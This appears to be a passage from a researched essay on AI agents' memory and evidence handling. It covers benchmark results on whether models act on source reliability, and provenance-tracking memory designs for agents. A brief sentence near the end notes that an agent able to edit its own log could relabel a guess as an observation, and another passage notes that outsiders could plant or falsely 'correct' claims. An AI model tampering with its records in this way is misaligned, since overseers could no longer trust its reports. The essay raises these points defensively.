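They also varied the number and sources of the reports. First, one speaker passed on an observation. Next, the same speaker repeated it, then a second speaker passed on the same observation, and finally the second speaker passed on a separate observation. Only the last change adds an evidence root. The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled cases. Its first column is a percentage, and the others show how far the model's choices moved, in percentage points.

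| Model | Names the better source | Records swapped | Same speaker repeats | Second speaker, same root | Second speaker, separate root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
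| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

Qwen3.8-27B named the better source 99.5 per cent of the time but never changed its choice when the records were swapped, whereas GPT-6 Sol always did. A developer who only asked the two models which source was more reliable would have found them almost identical.

This doesn't quite prove that Qwen was wrong. The cases also contain a trusted record from earlier in the day, and a model might reasonably think that binders seldom move. A source that is right seven times out of eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, and one that is right half the time adds no evidence. If the odds are 9 to 1 that the binder is still where the trusted record put it, a report from the better source that it has moved lowers those odds to 9 to 7, so the best guess stays the same. Because a forced choice can hide a large change in confidence, Zhang and colleagues did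 not mark either answer as correct. But some models were clearly affected by things that should not matter. Changing the order of the paragraphs shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, while swapping the records shifted them by less than one point.

The tests of repetition are easier to judge, because a faithful copy of an observation adds no evidence and so shouldn't change a model's answer. GPT-5.4 came closest to this standard. When one speaker repeated himself, Claude Opus 4.7 shifted by 17 points, and GPT-6 Sol shifted by 23 points in the other direction for no obvious reason. All six models responded more to a separate observation than to another speaker reporting the same one, which is encouraging for any system that records evidence roots.

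The response was not stable, however, so a model that passes one test of independence may fail another. In a part of the benchmark that also varied the sources' records and the quality of the evidence, a separate root moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points, although the model could match every message to its original observation.

### A ledger and a rule for reading it

If a model can identify the better source but doesn't act on that information, the information may need to be more prominent. The researchers tried several additions to the prompt on three Qwen models, using all 500 cases. One addition, a ledger, listed the facts by source and showed which reports came from the same original source. The table shows the effect of swapping the records, in percentage points.

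| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The facts about the sources, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, as a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a rule for using it | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped both larger models somewhat, but arranging them in a ledger added little or nothing. Most of the improvement came from the rule, which required the model to consider each source's record and the quality, independence and timing of the evidence. The model also had to avoid counting repeated reports from one original source as corroboration and avoid being influenced by the order of the text. The rule didn't indicate which answer to choose. It resembles section 4 but is much shorter. It helped these models, whereas Kwon's bare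 source labels mostly failed to help the access-control agents.

Even with the rule, the swap changed the larger models' choices in only about two-thirds of cases. The smallest model still ignored the sources' records, though it became more responsive to separate roots. The rule also made Qwen3.5-27B less sensitive to when events had happened, so an instruction about one kind of evidence can interfere with how a model handles another. The researchers did not try the rule on models from other developers. In a smaller test, Qwen3.8-27B did not respond even when they added the exact counts.

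When the prompt included a trusted record that settled the question, all three models answered correctly every time, under every version. Kwon found the same with the identity directory. The problem arises only when the agent has to weigh claims against each other.

### When to weigh and when to exclude

A reader who weighs evidence correctly can't expect to do worse by seeing more of it, apart from the time it takes, because she can give a poor report no weight. So the reason for excluding evidence has to be that the reader would weigh it incorrectly, the time it takes to read, or fairness to someone else.

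Suppose an access-control agent holds claims about users' clearances. Granting a legitimate request is worth 1 point and granting an improper one costs 4, so a grant is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 80 per cent likely to be true. Of 100 claims from office chat, 60 are true. Of 100 from managers, 90 are true. An agent that weighs correctly acts on the managers' claims and ignores the chat, while a credulous agent acts on everything:

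| Claims in the store | Weighs correctly | Believes everything | All claims excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from chat | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| 100 from managers | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Both | 50 | −50 | 0 |

The credulous agent does better when everything is excluded than when everything is admitted. But if an admission gate kept out only the chat, the agent would score 50 points, as many as the careful agent. The gate weighs claims in advance for a reader that can't. This works only if the gate has a record of where each claim came from, and if 80 per cent is the right threshold for every later use. But a rumour too weak to justify granting access may be good enough to justify looking someone up in the directory.

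A developer can therefore safely label claims and let the agent weigh them if its decisions have been shown to change with the label. Zhang and colleagues' swap is a good way to test this. The developer gives the agent the same case twice, with the reliable and unreliable sources exchanged, and checks whether it acts differently. Asking the agent which source it trusts is no substitute. The developer should repeat the test after changing the model or the prompt, since both greatly affected the results. Letting the agent weigh claims without this test is also tolerable if mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as opening the wrong log file first.

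Exclusion is safer if the agent fails the test and a mistake would do serious harm, or if an outsider could plant the claim. It has the least downside when the original is easy to check. If the log still exists, making the agent open it before acting on "The payment test failed" takes a few seconds and gives developers a reason to keep the log. If the log is gone and nobody can rerun the test, exclusion discards the only evidence, which was Bentham's complaint.

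Neither approach ensures fairness. Suppose the store contains the entry "The contractor leaked the password", and the agent correctly estimates that it is 85 per cent likely to be true. If the agent cuts off the contractor's access on that basis, he may be one of the 15 in 100 who did nothing, with no way to find out who accused him or to answer the accusation. Weighing the evidence better would not help him. He needs to confront his accuser, as Raleigh asked to do, or at least to know the accuser's name and have a human listen to his reply.

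## A memory that records where each claim came from

A contractor accused of leaking a password can learn who accused him only if the AI agent saved the accuser's name with the accusation. Many memory stores save little more than the claim. Agent Zero Memory, which Zero Labs described in August 2026, is meant to save each claim's source as well.

### Sources and inferences in separate layers

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system that keeps and indexes all the conversations, files and items from connected services, such as email, that it receives. From this material it builds three further memories: a timeline of events, a graph linking people and projects to those events, and a set of short documents about lasting facts such as the user's preferences. It also keeps facts read directly from a source separate from "experience", which it has inferred and may revise. A bad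 inference can't overwrite the source, though it can still mislead a reader.

The documents about lasting facts have the strictest rule. Software copies them from the user's own notes by a fixed mapping, so a model has no chance to add anything. (Zhu and Wu also list these documents among the products of a language model's analysis, so it is unclear how strictly the rule applies.)

Each stored item has an origin tag, a creation time that never changes and a pointer to its evidence, which may lead through summaries to the raw text. The tags are SCAN, INFER, DOC, DIALOGUE and MANUAL. INFER marks the model's own conclusions, which most stores don't separate from everything else. But the other tags seem to describe the channel a claim arrived through. If one user saw a manager promote Alice and another heard a rumour about it, both claims would presumably get the tag DIALOGUE, though a court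 would treat them very differently.

A rule called the citation lock governs answers. If *O* is the set of items the system opened while working on a question and *C* is the set it cites, then

$$C \subseteq O$$

Each claim in the answer must also have support from an item in *C*, or the system must decline to answer. Zhu and Wu overstate the effect of this rule when they conclude that it structurally excludes fabrication. Software can easily check whether the system opened an item, but checking whether the item supports the claim requires interpreting both. An agent could open the colleague's message about the payment server, cite it, and still assert that the change broke the test.

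When a task ends, the system saves useful notes from it to lasting memory and files them as experience, so they stay marked as inferences. The marking matters because agents in one organisation can share this memory, and one agent's mistaken lesson could reach all of them.

### What the benchmark scores measure

Agent Zero Memory answered 95.60 per cent of the questions correctly on LongMemEval, a 500-question test about long chat histories, and 93.60 per cent on LoCoMo, which has 1,540 questions. The best earlier results that Zhu and Wu found were 94.87 per cent on LongMemEval, from a system called Mastra, and 92.50 per cent on LoCoMo, from mem0.

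The 0.73-point lead on LongMemEval amounts to fewer than four of the 500 questions. The standard error of a score near 95 per cent is about 0.9 points, so a lead this small from a single run could easily be chance. The systems' developers also used their own test set-ups, and Mastra must have calculated its score of 94.87 per cent differently, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions.

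Zhu and Wu ran the system with eight language models on LongMemEval, and the scores differed by only 3.4 points. They take this as a sign that quality depends more on the memory than on the model. The LoCoMo results fit this less well. Scores ranged from 81.1 to 93.6 per cent across seven models, and only one beat mem0's reported score.

Neither score shows whether recording origins helped. Zhu and Wu tested the system with search restricted to a single method, which lowered the scores by at most 1.8 points, but they did not remove any of the three memories or the citation lock to measure the effect. They also leave calibration to future work, so a stated confidence of 0.9 doesn't yet mean the answer is right nine times in ten. Both benchmarks reward correct answers about past conversations, so a system could do very well while labelling a rumour and an observation identically, as long as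 it remembered both.

Better tests are scarce. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do, including 25 entries for benchmarks and datasets. None of those benchmarks evaluates the whole chain from a source to the agent's final claim or action.

### Links back to the original words

Zep, whose knowledge graph dropped "rumor has it" in Kwon's test, also keeps every source word for word and links each fact to its sources. The company's own account, Zep (2026), explains why one source pointer per fact is not enough. In its example, a model puts together the sentence "Patient has a penicillin allergy" from a hospital record, a laboratory report and something the patient typed into a chat. A single pointer would lose two of the three sources. It would also fail when the graph merges "J. Smith" with "John Smith", because each name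 has its own sources.

Zep attaches a set of sources to each fact. When a new source repeats or contradicts the fact, Zep adds that source to the set. When it merges two entries, it keeps the sources of both. If a later source contradicts a fact, Zep keeps the fact but records when it stopped being true and which source contradicted it.

A developer can then choose how to handle a fact with mixed sources. For an allergy, one unverified remark should be enough to stop a prescription, because overlooking a real allergy could kill the patient. Before accepting that a patient has consented to surgery, the agent should require every source to be verified. As with the letters to General Motors, the right standard depends on how someone wants to use the claim.

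But three links may not be three independent reports. The doctor may have entered the allergy in the hospital record because the patient mentioned it, so the record and the chat would have the same original source. Zep links to the documents, but someone still has to find out how each document's writer knew.

Reading originals takes time, so *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests TierMem, a store that opens them only when necessary. TierMem keeps an unchangeable log in pages, along with short summaries that each link to the pages they came from. A small model reads the summaries that match a question and decides whether they are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the system opens the linked pages and can save what it finds as a new summary with its own links.

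TierMem is designed this way because whoever writes a summary doesn't know what people will ask later. A summary that reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences" omits what someone would need to know to judge whether a snack is safe. On LoCoMo, 75.5 per cent of answers were correct with the summaries alone, 85.1 per cent with TierMem and 87.3 per cent with the full log. The researchers report that TierMem used 54.1 per cent fewer input tokens than the full log, but the reduction is about 46 per cent if the small model's input tokens are included.

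Removing the links, which forced the system to search the whole log, lowered accuracy only modestly, from 85.1 to 83.6 per cent. The harder problem was noticing that a summary was inadequate. Of 378 questions that the system got wrong using summaries alone, the small model accepted the summaries for 106 without opening the log, though they contained the answer to only 10 of those.

### A record and three rules

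A memory store could combine these designs with the distinctions from evidence law by keeping the following record for each claim. The format as a whole is untested.

| Field | What it holds | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement, with its hedges | The model |
| Origin | First-hand, relayed or inferred | Software, using the rules below |
| Speaker | The person, tool or agent that made the statement | Software |
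| Evidence root | The original observation, or "unknown" | Software, from the parent claims |
| Parent claims | The records that the claim rests on | The model |
| Original wording | The exact text, or a link to it | Software |
| Time | When the speaker made the statement | Software |
| Checks passed | What someone compared the claim with | Whoever ran the check |

The origin follows from how the agent obtained the claim and from the origins of its parents. If first-hand ranks above relayed and relayed above inferred, then

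$$\text{origin}(c) = \min\big(\text{step}(c),\ \text{origin}(p_1),\ \dots,\ \text{origin}(p_n)\big)$$

*p*₁ to *pₙ* are the parent claims. The step is first-hand if software copied a tool result, relayed if the agent took the claim from someone's statement, and inferred if the model added anything. A summary therefore has the weakest origin among its parent claims. A faithful summary of a log entry and a rumour is relayed, but it becomes inferred if the model adds that one caused the other.

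Restating a claim never upgrades it. If an agent writes the same conclusion in a summary, a ticket and a handover note, all three records share the same parents and evidence root. A store with this rule would treat repetition much as the Supreme Court treated the girl's later statements in *Tome*.

Only new evidence can strengthen a claim, either a fresh observation, such as another test run, or a report with a separate evidence root. If the root is unknown, the store shouldn't count the report as separate, since two colleagues who report the same thing may both have heard it from a third.

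The ranking is crude, because a careful inference from two logs is often more reliable than a fifth-hand rumour. It works better as a guide to what needs checking than as a measure of probability. A causal claim stays "inferred" even after a decisive experiment, because the agent observes the test results and infers the cause. The experiment is recorded under "Checks passed", so an agent that read only the origin would miss it. Agents also need a rule for acting on these fields, because in the experiments described earlier, labels alone often didn't change their decisions.

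### When a premise falls

Parent claims also let a system withdraw conclusions when a premise fails. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that does this, called a truth maintenance system. It stores the reasons for each belief and follows them to find whatever depended on the failed premise.

Doyle's program marked each belief as "in" or "out" and had to keep all the "in" beliefs consistent. de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, instead labelled each belief with the sets of basic assumptions that would support it. Suppose assumption A leads to one conclusion, assumption C leads to another, and a third conclusion needs both. If A and C turn out to be incompatible, only the third conclusion is lost. The labels show that the other two still hold under their own assumptions.

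De Kleer's basic assumptions do roughly the job of evidence roots. If *L(c)* is the collection of support sets for a claim *c*, and *D* is the set of sources that have failed, the claim stands when at least one support set contains no failed source:

$$\text{there is an } S \in L(c) \text{ such that } S \cap D = \varnothing$$

Withdrawing a claim is different from denying it. De Kleer points out in a footnote that not believing something is not the same as believing its opposite. A court makes a similar distinction when it excludes a statement without finding it false.

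*NAQD Env* (2026) tested whether three models would withdraw whatever no longer held when told to, using 350 scenarios and three prompts for each. The models withdrew at most 6 per cent of what they should have, and only one of 3,150 runs fully matched the correct result. Ordinary software does this easily if someone has given it the right links between statements. The program in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) takes under a microsecond to find everything that depends on a retracted statement.

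In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents that publish software. In one simulated history, an agent checks a library, and the library passes. The library uses a model signed with a security key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and afterwards asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's search finds the note that the library passed but not the message about the key, because that message never mentioned the library.

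With an ordinary memory that stores facts separately, the agent published 62 per cent of the items that should have failed because something they depended on had failed. A system called Tether records what each test result depends on when the agent writes the result down. With Tether, the agent published 0.3 per cent of such items and ran 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

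Two details of Tether are worth copying. Its instructions forbid the model to record a pass it has only inferred, so only the checking tool can produce one. The software also recalculates which results still stand each time the agent reads them, without changing the stored records. When the researchers stored the withdrawals instead, the share of bad items published rose from 0.3 to 2.0 per cent, because values that nobody had stated confused the model that later updated the store.

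Tether depends on having the links. The share rose to 9.4 per cent when users described a dependency in a session before the one with the test result, and to 22.1 per cent when they described it in a later session.

An earlier claim can stop being true without anyone saying so. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who changes destination, which makes a hotel recommendation for the old city out of date, whereas a later chat about trains doesn't affect the plan. TRACE has a model propose possible conflicts, then checks each one against the original messages before withdrawing anything.

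An agent could also delete the bad source and rebuild its memory from what remains, but a language model writes something different each time. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) built a knowledge graph twice from the same 300 medical abstracts, and the two versions differed in 29,475 items. Leaving out 61 retracted papers changed only 6,248 items, so the effect of the retractions couldn't be distinguished from the ordinary variation between rebuilds.

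### The failed test, from log to retraction

With these rules, the coding agent at the online shop would write three quite different records on Monday morning:

| Field | Test result | Server change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The payment test failed | Someone changed the payment server last night | The server change probably broke the payment test |
| Origin | First-hand | Relayed | Inferred |
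| Speaker | Test program | The colleague, by name | Coding agent |
| Evidence root | Monday's test run | Unknown | Monday's test run, and unknown |
| Parent claims | None | None | Test result, server change |
| Original wording | "payment: FAILED" | "someone changed the payment server last night" | As in the claim |
| Time | Monday, 09:10 | Monday, 09:25 | Monday, 09:40 |
| Checks passed | Matches the log | Matches the chat message | None |

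The colleague didn't say in her message whether she saw the server change herself or heard about it, so the original source of the claim is unknown. The best time to ask her how she knows is now, while she remembers.

That evening, consolidation writes a summary. The coding agent then hands this to the coordinating agent, which uses it to plan the next release. On Tuesday the colleague corrects herself:

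| Field | Summary | Release plan | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The payment failure probably came from a server change | The release must wait until someone restores the old server settings | The change was to the search server, not the payment server |
| Origin | Inferred | Inferred | Relayed |
| Speaker | Coding agent | Coordinating agent | The colleague |
| Evidence root | Monday's test run, and unknown | Monday's test run, and unknown | Unknown |
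| Parent claims | Cause | Summary | None, but it retracts "Server change" |
| Original wording | Link to "Cause" | As in the claim | "sorry, it was the search server" |
| Time | Monday, 17:00 | Monday, 17:30 | Tuesday, 08:50 |
| Checks passed | Keeps "probably" | None | Matches the chat message |

The summary gained nothing from the rewriting. If it had lost the word "probably", a comparison with its parent would have revealed this.

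The handover could also have turned a first-hand claim into a relayed one. If the coding agent had told the coordinator in its own words that the payment test failed, the coordinator would have needed to open the log to get a first-hand claim. The claim's root would still have been Monday's test run.

After the correction, the software withdraws "Server change" and follows the links to withdraw the cause, the summary and the release plan as well. It keeps the test result, which never depended on the colleague. Without the links, an agent searching on Tuesday for notes about the release would find the plan and probably miss the colleague's apology, which doesn't mention the release.

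The correction is also a relayed claim, and the colleague might have been right the first time. Under the amended Rule 801(d)(1)(A), a jury could hear both of her accounts and choose between them. Automatic withdrawal instead always favours the later one, which is acceptable here because it only makes the agent check. Letting anyone retract any claim would be a mistake, because an outsider could then disable true claims by "correcting" them.

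Suppose the agent now opens the shop's change register and finds that an engineer logged her own change to the payment server at two in the morning. The claims then have these support sets:

| Claim | Support sets | Without the colleague's message |
|---|---|---|
| The payment test failed | {log} | Stands |
| The payment server changed | {message}, {register} | Stands on the register |
| The change broke the test | {log, message}, {log, register} | Has its premises back, but is still an inference |

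The software can restore the last claim to the list of possible explanations, but it can't tell whether an expired certificate was to blame.

### Who writes the labels

The software around an agent can record which text came from a tool and who sent a message without using a model. The parents are harder to record, because only the model can report what its conclusion rests on, and it may be wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish links that the software logged, links that someone inferred afterwards and links that the agent declared, and they consider the declared links the weakest. According to *MemShift* (2026), a list of citations made when an item is written can't be relied on to include everything the item depends on.

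Choudhary measured how good such declarations are. A model built the graph of medical abstracts and gave a "receipt" for each thing it wrote, listing alternative sets of source statements, each enough to support it. Choudhary then removed some sources and gave the model the rest five times to see whether it still reached the same conclusion.

Receipts for narrow claims, such as whether two names refer to the same gene, agreed with this test 68 per cent of the time when the retracted papers were removed and 85 per cent of the time in another deletion test. Receipts for whole summaries were wrong about two-thirds of the time, nearly always because they kept a summary that had lost its support. The model had listed evidence for individual sentences, but the software treated each list as support for the whole summary, so it kept the summary if the evidence for any one sentence survived. With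 a separate receipt for each sentence, agreement rose to 100 and 88 per cent in the two deletion tests.

If any rewriting by a model counts as an inference, nearly everything in a store will soon be marked "inferred", and the label will no longer help anyone decide what to check. Smaller claims also partly solve this problem, because a sentence copied from a log can keep its own origin even when the next sentence is a guess. But they may be unpleasant to read. When Choudhary asked for a receipt per sentence, the model replaced 181 sentences averaging 16 words with 857 averaging 7.

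Correct labels are also of little use if someone can change them later. The survey found few reports of tamper protection among the tracing systems it reviewed. An agent that can edit its own log could relabel a guess as an observation.

### Storage, privacy and deletion

The labels take up little space. In Choudhary's graph, receipts took more space than an ordinary list of sources would, and the difference was about 10 per cent of the whole graph's size. Storing the original text takes more space and creates a privacy problem, because a full log keeps remarks that a summary would leave out. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) recommends that systems storing personal information collect less of it, limit how long they keep it, and let users correct or delete both memories and the links between them.

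Truth maintenance makes deletion requests harder to honor because it works best when no entries are deleted. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, keep outdated entries on purpose. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the old address is wrong for restaurant tips but right for a question about where the user used to live. But a user who asks the company to forget Sydney wants the old address deleted.

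Zep deletes a fact only when no remaining source supports it. If the patient's chat is deleted, the allergy stays because the hospital record and laboratory report still support it, while a preference mentioned only in the chat disappears. This works for individual facts, but Zep doesn't rewrite the summaries of people or things that other sources still support, so a deleted detail could survive in those summaries. Choudhary notes that a model may still be able to reproduce a claim from its training after every source for it is gone, and that the test with receipts would then count the claim as supported.

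Deleting a source for privacy doesn't show that the source was wrong. For the payment test, it might be better to keep the claim and mark it "log deleted" to show that it can no longer be checked. That wouldn't help a patient who wants the claim itself erased.

### A link is not yet support

Even a link made in good faith may lead to a passage that doesn't support the claim. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) encountered this problem while working with journalists on police records, and describe it in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*. A reporter might need to search a 35-page file for the names of the officers who used force, and the project has more than 3,500 cases. If a model gives a name and points to the right sentences, the reporter can check the name in a minute.

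The researchers had three models answer questions about documents and then identify the sentences their answers were based on. They then gave a model the same question with only those sentences. It gave the original answer in about half to three-quarters of cases, depending on which model had chosen the sentences.

They therefore define provenance as verifiable if the same model gives an equivalent answer from the selected passage alone, and minimal if removing any one sentence from it changes the answer. Such a passage can be found by deleting one sentence at a time and asking again, but for documents of about 9,000 tokens this took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. Their program, BLIP, finds one for roughly the cost of asking the question once.

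This test would catch a citation to the wrong page, but not a mistake the model repeats during the test. If the coding agent's model receives only the log line and the colleague's message, it may well conclude again that the server change broke the test. The link would pass because those two texts did lead the model to its conclusion. A reporter who reads the selected sentences may notice that the officer they name was only a witness, but the model could miss this every time.
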